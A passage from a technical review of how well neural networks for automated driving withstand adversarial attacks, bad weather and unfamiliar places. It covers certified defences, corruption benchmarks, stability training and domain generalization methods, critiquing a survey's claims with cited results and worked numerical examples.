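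There is also a theoretical reason to doubt claims of very robust detectors. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr proved in 2021 that a detector robust to changes of size up to ε could be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The defender searches all images within ε/2 of the received one until the detector accepts one, and outputs its label. The search succeeds because the original image is in range and the detector accepts it. Any accepted image lies within ε of the original, so the detector's guarantee means that its label is correct. The search would be far too slow to run in practice, but a very robust detector would still imply a robust classifier that nobody knows how to train directly.

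### Redundant networks and extra tasks

Bär, Hüger and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the survey, tested a defence on driving scenes in *On the Robustness of Redundant Teacher-Student Frameworks for Semantic Segmentation* (2019). It uses three networks: a fixed teacher, a fixed student, and a second student that keeps adapting. A new training loss, inverse feature matching, pushes the adaptive student's internal features away from the fixed student's, so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the other.

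They measured quality by mean intersection over union (mean IoU), the overlap between predicted and true areas averaged over the classes. On Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, the new method raised mean IoU on attacked images from about 35% to about 80% of the value for clean images.

However, the attacks came from the fixed student. They represent an attacker who has a copy of the network as shipped but can't follow how the other student changes afterwards. Such an attacker is plausible, but weaker than those who broke the defences above. Adaptation on the road also complicates the safety argument, because tests done before release were run on a network that the car no longer uses.

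A follow-up, *Robust Semantic Segmentation by Redundant Networks with a Layer-Specific Loss Contribution* (2020), added a majority vote to detect and correct errors, and reported a gain of more than 20 percentage points in mean IoU for the adaptive student. Voting helps most if the networks fail independently. If each of the three mislabels a given pixel 20% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong 10.4% of the time. If an attack transfers perfectly, all three fail together and the figure stays at 20%. In their introduction, Fingscheidt and colleagues call this problem "the curse of correlation" when discussing another chapter, on redundant sensor systems.

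In *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (2020), Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt train a network to estimate each pixel's distance from the camera along with its class. The distance task is self-supervised, so the network learns it from the recordings themselves, without extra labels. Both tasks share the first part of the network, so the shared features have to capture the scene's shape as well as its appearance. They report that this training makes segmentation more robust to several types of noise and to adversarial attacks.

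Training a network on an extra task such as depth estimation is attractive for a carmaker, because a car needs depth estimates anyway. But an attacker who has the weights can still compute every gradient, so the extra task doesn't protect the network by itself, and any gain in robustness has to be demonstrated under strong attacks. The preprint cites the paper only for its shared features and doesn't mention robustness.

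### Compression can undo a defence

A network in a car has to run on a small computer, so developers remove weights or store them with fewer digits. Kappel and Varghese report in the survey that compressing a network naively makes it less robust to attack, even if its accuracy on clean images does not change. They cite methods that preserve robustness by optimising for robustness and size at the same time. Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classification on small datasets.

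For a safety argument, the practical consequence is that robustness tests have to use the compressed network that will be in the car.

Kappel and Varghese credit Dhillon and colleagues with improving robustness by randomly dropping some of a network's internal signals. Athalye and colleagues had already completely broken this defence, along with five others, in 2018, reducing its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The survey cites both the defence and the paper that broke it, in different chapters, without connecting them.

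### Proofs instead of attacks

The survey barely covers certified defences, which would end this cycle of claims and refutations. Kapoor mentions one way of limiting a network's Lipschitz constant, and the section on formal testing has a short passage on proofs. The preprint's bibliography lists nothing on randomized smoothing or convex relaxation, though well-known papers on both had appeared by 2019.

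The Lipschitz constant L of a network limits how fast its output can change: if the input moves by a Euclidean distance d, the vector of class scores moves by at most L·d. Suppose the top class leads the runner-up by a margin m. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 times the distance that the whole vector moves. The answer therefore can't change as long as

‖δ‖ < m / (√2·L)

With m = 2 and L = 1, the guaranteed radius is 1.41. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this allows every value to change at once by just under one brightness step.

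The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7, and the radius falls to about 0.025. The network's true constant may be much smaller, but the proof can only use the bound. Cissé and colleagues, whom Kapoor cites, therefore keep each layer's constant at or below one, though this makes large margins harder to learn. In 2022, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues designed a network whose constant is one by construction. They certified about 40% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, but the network's accuracy on clean images was only about 55%.

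A formal proof can show that a network's label stays the same for every image within ε of one given photograph. Heinzemann, Schwalbe and Woehrle list this as a typical property to verify. They also object that a prover needs a formal description of the inputs and of the property to check, which is hard to give for the contents of an image. That objection applies to a requirement such as "detect every pedestrian", but not to keeping the label the same around a given photograph. Convex relaxation proves this by replacing each unit's response with a simpler region that encloses it, and then bounding the output over the whole region. The bounds are safe but often too loose for large networks.

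Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the method its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* in 2019. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classify each copy, and output the most common label. Suppose this label has probability p. An attacker who shifts the image by δ can, in the worst case, reduce the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label stays in the majority as long as this is above one half, which gives the radius

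R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The noise is much larger, with a typical length of about 194 for the image above. This is the same gap between random and adversarial changes.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, by removing the noise with a publicly available image generator before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier. This pre-processing works with an unmodified network and does not depend on hiding gradients, so it is close to what Bär, Ghobadi and Hammam asked for. It is also slow, since Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image and a car's camera takes about thirty images a second.

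Fischer, Baader and Vechev extended smoothing to segmentation in 2021. Each pixel needs its own guarantee, and a Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so a 0.1% risk of error per pixel could produce about 2,100 false guarantees. Their method corrects for this and leaves a pixel unlabelled if the evidence is too weak.

These radii don't cover patch attacks, which change a few pixels by a large amount. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) blanks out parts of the image with masks chosen so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, the procedure provably returns the right label whatever the patch shows. PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the image, and classified 83.9% of clean images correctly.

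For segmentation, Yatsura and colleagues proposed a related method in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022). It also works with existing networks. On a standard set of everyday scenes, it certified the labels of 48% of pixels, on average, against a patch covering 0.5% of the image. In a Cityscapes image, such a patch would be about 102 pixels square, so the guarantee might cover a sticker on a sign but not a billboard close to the road.

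## Can training prepare a network for bad weather and new places?

Snow covers the whole image and has no fixed size, so the certificates described above don't apply to it. Developers instead disturb some test images, measure how far the network's score falls, and change the training until it falls less. Choosing the right disturbances is the hard part, because a network trained to cope with one kind often fails on another.

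### How to measure corruption robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average:

E[P(f(c(x)) = y)]

Here c is a corruption, a procedure that disturbs the image x, and P is the probability that the network f still gives the correct answer y. E averages over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur in the real world. Adversarial robustness uses the worst case within an allowed amount of disturbance instead of this average.

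Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 computer-generated corruptions to ImageNet photographs: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness) and four digital effects, such as JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity. Developers are supposed to keep these corruptions out of training, so that the test measures how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on.

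For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the network's error rates at the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (E₁ + … + E₅ for AlexNet)

The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 results, and the division stops the hardest corruptions from dominating it. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scores 76.7%.

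A network can lower its corruption error just by doing better on clean images, without becoming more robust. Suppose AlexNet's error rises from 40% on clean images to 70% in fog, and a newer network's rises from 20% to 50%. The newer network's corruption error is 50/70, or 71%, even though fog raises both networks' error by 30 points. A relative version of the measure subtracts each network's clean error first, which gives 30/30, or 100%. By that measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

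The mean corruption error also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although the definition takes into account how often each one occurs. A carmaker can't ignore those frequencies, because the better network can depend on where the car will drive. Suppose network A misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 40% in snow, and network B misses 2% and 10%. A is better where it snows 1% of the time, missing 1.4% of pedestrians overall to B's 2.1%, but B is better where it snows 10% of the time, missing 2.8% to A's 4.9%.

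### Augmentation and stability training

Data augmentation can help prepare a network for new conditions by adding altered copies of the training images under the same labels. Kappel's section of the survey by Houben and colleagues lists many variants, including flipping, cropping, changing the contrast and erasing random patches. The benefit is often narrow, though. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which training on one type of blur did not help with other types.

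Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) proposed an alternative in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*. The network processes a clean image x and a disturbed copy x′, and training minimises

L₀(x) + α·D(f(x), f(x′))

L₀ is the usual loss, computed on the clean image only. D measures how much the network's outputs differ between the clean image x and the disturbed image x′, and α sets the weight of D. For classification, D is the cross-entropy −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x′), summed over the possible labels y. With two labels, if the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 90% in the clean image but only 50% in the disturbed one, D is 0.69. If the probability is 90% in both, D falls to 0.33, its minimum for that clean output.

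Zheng and colleagues made the disturbed copies by adding random noise to each pixel. They left these copies out of L₀ because ordinary augmentation with such noise had made the network worse at its main task. On an image-ranking test, strong noise lowered the score from 7,312 to 5,065. The extra term doesn't need labels, but it measures only whether the network's outputs are consistent, so a network can do well on it by missing the same pedestrian in both sunshine and fog.

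The original experiments covered JPEG compression, resizing and cropping. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) tested stability training more widely in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*. On ImageNet photographs, it matched or beat data augmentation for specific distortions and helped more consistently against distortions not seen in training.

Kapoor's objection in the survey that stability training "does not scale to many augmentations at the same time" seems to conflict with results from a paper Kapoor had co-written a few months earlier. *A Self-Supervised Feature Map Augmentation (FMA) Loss and Combined Augmentations Finetuning* (Kapoor, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a loss that penalises differences between a network's feature maps (its internal responses) for a clean image and a distorted one. The team fine-tuned classifiers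 on several types of distortion together, and the new loss raised accuracy by an average of 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.04 on ImageNet. Stability training on the same mixture raised it by 8.86 and 8.27 points, so it handled many augmentations about as well.

Those averages flatter both methods a little. They include images with several distortions at once, which account for most of the gain. Over the seven single distortions, the new loss gained only about 3 points on CIFAR-10. The test distortions were also the ones used in training, so the experiment can't tell a carmaker what would happen in weather that nobody simulated. (The 2022 chapter in the book by Fingscheidt and colleagues cites this paper among defences against adversarial attacks, although it tested only ordinary distortions.)

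### Was a proper evaluation "largely missing"?

Kapoor's main complaint is about testing. Researchers measure corruption robustness on standard lists of corruptions, which may not matter for a given application. Kapoor writes that a thorough method that starts from the disturbances a system will really meet is "largely missing in the current literature", and the 2022 chapter keeps this sentence.

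Two 2019 studies missing from the survey's bibliography had already run these tests on street scenes. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the 15 corruptions to Cityscapes, and the average precision of a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 36.4 to 12.2. The same detector kept 60% of its score on PASCAL VOC, a collection of simpler everyday photographs, compared with 33% on Cityscapes. Street scenes contain many small objects, which are easily lost.

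They then repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which changes textures but leaves shapes mostly intact. Training on the originals and the repainted copies together raised the score on corrupted street scenes to 17.2 and barely changed the score on clean ones, which was 36.3. Training on the repainted copies alone lowered the clean score to 28.5.

Michaelis and colleagues also checked whether the gain carried over to more natural conditions:

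| Test images | Ordinary training | With repainted copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 15 corruptions | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes, dense simulated fog | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| Real driving, rain | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Real driving, snow | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| Real driving, night | 21.5 | 22.5 |

The fog is realistic, and so dense that only 37% of the light from an object 50 metres away gets through. The benefit is large in this test, but a point or less on real photographs. Michaelis and colleagues point out that many of the "rainy" photographs show only wet roads, so there was little degradation to correct. But at night the detector lost 8.5 points, and training on the repainted copies recovered only 1 of them. The researchers conclude that results on artificial corruptions predict results on natural ones. The direction agrees in every row, but a safety argument would also need the size of the effect,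 which the artificial tests overstate.

Kamann and Rother (2019) did the same kind of test for segmentation in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. They thought the standard corruptions unrealistic and added some of their own, including blur computed from lens designs and camera noise that is stronger in dark areas. These are some of their mean IoU scores on Cityscapes, for networks trained on clean images:

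| Network | Clean | Lens blur | Fog | Snow | Standard noise | Camera noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ with MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 47.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 26.9 |
| DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 64.1 | 18.8 | 14.9 | 50.2 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 80.3 | 67.9 | 12.4 | 5.5 | 29.7 |

Fog lowers the Xception-71 network's score by 14.5 points and snow by nearly 60, so "robust to bad weather" is too vague for a safety argument. Scores also depend on how realistic the image corruption is. Lens blur is almost harmless, and the same network scores more than three times as high with realistic camera noise as with the standard kind. The noise scores cover only the three mildest levels, because noise did so much damage.

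GSCNN is the best network on clean images but the worst of the three in snow. Kamann and Rother found a similar trade-off when they used a component that an automatic search had designed for clean accuracy. The clean score rose from 78.6 to 78.8, while the score under impulse noise (random wrong pixels) fell from 10.8 to 2.8. This supports the earlier point that a hyperparameter search needs disturbed validation images.

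So Kapoor overlooked relevant work. Both studies used driving images, and Kamann and Rother modelled real cameras. But a narrower version of the complaint still holds, because neither study started from the conditions in which a particular car would operate or weighted its results by how often those conditions occur.

### Newer tests, and what the standard asks for

Researchers have since built better test sets. ACDC, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool published in 2021, contains real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. *Cityscape-Adverse* (2024) uses an image generator to add rain or darkness to Cityscapes scenes or change their season, and reuses the original pixel labels. This saves a great deal of labelling, but the labels are wrong wherever the generator moves or erases something, so its developers filtered the validation images. They also trained networks on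 the edited scenes and tested them on real bad-weather images. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) combines reliability and generalization tests for segmentation and detection.

Test images can't show which conditions matter or how well a network must perform. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, leaves those decisions to the manufacturer, who must justify them. The manufacturer has to derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training and test data suit the intended conditions of use, and support the result with an assurance argument. The specification contains no list of corruptions or pass mark. Under it, the manufacturer has to do the kind of application-specific analysis that Kapoor missed, and the benchmarks can supply some of the evidence.

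### What counts as a new place

Fog and snow are also examples of domain shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. In the survey's section on domains, Rosenzweig defines a domain as a set of possible inputs together with a probability distribution over them. Images from a summer afternoon in Stuttgart and a winter night in Tromsø come from the same set of possible inputs, but with very different probabilities. A new camera or a street carnival can also shift the distribution.

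Rosenzweig also gives a broader definition, in which the distribution covers images and their correct labels together. This definition may be needed when a car crosses a border. Yellow lane markings in Germany are temporary and override the white ones, while in the United States a yellow line separates opposing traffic. The images may look alike even though the correct label has changed, and no amount of training on German images will teach a network the American meaning.

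Mualla's section separates three problems by what the developer knows about the target domain:

| Problem | What the developer has from the target domain |
|---|---|
| Supervised domain adaptation | A few labelled images |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Images without labels |
| Domain generalization | Nothing |

A carmaker that plans to sell in Norway can send a camera car there and use domain adaptation to adjust its network to the footage. Domain generalization is meant for places and conditions that nobody thought to record.

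### Training for a domain nobody has recorded

Mualla describes a method that aims to stop the network from relying on texture, which varies between domains more than shape does. It uses grey-level co-occurrence matrices, which count how often each pair of brightness values occurs side by side. These counts are good for identifying textures but poor for recognising digits, so they seem to capture style rather than content. The method trains the network so that its decision doesn't correlate with these counts, and it doesn't require images to be labelled by domain.

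Another approach adds copies of the training images repainted in the styles of artworks or other domains. Michaelis and colleagues did this with street scenes, although they present the method as protection against corruptions. The survey covers corruptions and domain generalization in separate sections, which makes it easy to miss how much they have in common.

A third family of methods uses a domain discriminator, a second network that tries to guess from the main network's internal features which domain an image came from. The part that computes the features trains to minimise

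L_task − λ·L_domain

where L_task is the loss on the actual task, L_domain is the discriminator's loss, and λ balances them. If the discriminator can do no better than chance, the features no longer reveal the domain. This can go too far. Pedestrians are common in city images and rare in motorway images, so a feature that reveals a pedestrian also gives away the domain, and training will push against it.

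Mualla calls this "a kind of adversarial training" because the two networks work against each other. Elsewhere in the survey and in this text, the term means training on adversarial examples, which is unrelated. Training against a discriminator does not expose a network to attacks, so an engineer should not list the network as defended against them.

Meta-learning rehearses the shift instead. The developer splits the training data into domains, holds one back, and looks for weights θ that minimise

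F(θ) + β·G(θ − α∇F(θ))

F is the loss on the domains in use and G is the loss on the one held back. The held-back domain changes from step to step. The expression in brackets gives the weights after one training step on F, so minimising the formula favours weights from which learning in one domain also helps in another. For a small step size α, the second term is roughly β·G(θ) − αβ·∇F·∇G. The product of the gradients is large when both point the same way, so training favours changes that suit both domains.

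Mualla's main concern is that most of these methods require changes to the network, the data or the optimisation procedure. Mualla sees meta-learning as an attempt to avoid this because it works with any model. Adding repainted images is at least as convenient, since it changes neither the network nor the loss.

### Measuring the distance between domains

Instead of training a discriminator, a developer can measure how far apart two sets of features are and add that distance to the loss. Estimating the full probability distribution of such features is hopeless because they have too many dimensions. The maximum mean discrepancy avoids this by comparing individual points. Its square is

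MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ come from one domain, y and y′ come from the other, and the kernel k measures how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which for a width of 1 is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2). It equals 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones.

Suppose each domain has a single point, one at 0 and the other at 1. Each point is identical to itself, so the first two terms are 1, and the squared distance is 2 − 2·exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.79. If the points are at 0 and 0.1, it is 2 − 2·exp(−0.005) ≈ 0.01. In practice, the averages are taken over many images, and training lowers the distance by gradient descent.

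If the kernel is too narrow for the gap between two domains, the gradient is close to zero and training can't pull them together. For example, points at 0 and 5 already give a squared distance of almost exactly 2, the maximum, and so do points at 0 and 10. The survey describes the measure only in words and doesn't mention this problem.

### Do the special methods beat ordinary training?

In July 2020, nine months before the preprint, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared such methods on seven image classification datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They gave each method the same network and the same effort in choosing hyperparameters. None of the specialised methods beat carefully tuned ordinary training on the pooled data by more than about one percentage point on average.

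They also noticed that many papers never explained how they had chosen the hyperparameters. A developer who tunes a method on images from the target domain is using information that is supposed to be unavailable in domain generalization. The 2022 chapter doesn't cite this study, and its list of approaches gives the impression that many of them work. The evidence in 2020 indicated that most of the reported gains came from uneven tuning, but it covered only classification, so the methods might still do more for segmentation.

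The larger gains for driving have since come from pretraining. A vision foundation model is a large network that has learned general features from an enormous collection of images, and developers can adapt it to segmentation by training a small number of extra weights. Wei, Chen and colleagues did this in *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior* (2024) and reached a mean IoU of 78.4% on Cityscapes without using any real street scenes in the segmentation training. Kamann and Rother's best DeepLabv3+ network had scored about the same after training on Cityscapes itself.

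In *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025), Zhang and Tan combined a vision foundation model with a model trained on images and text. After training on labelled scenes from a video game, their system averaged 68.2% on real street scenes. After training on one collection of real scenes, it scored 71.9% on others.

These results make domain generalization look far more achievable than it did in 2021, but they also make it less clear what counts as a new domain. The pretraining collections are too large for anyone to check every image, and may well include streets like those in the test. A carmaker who wants to claim that a network works in places it has never seen would need test recordings made after the pretraining data was collected.
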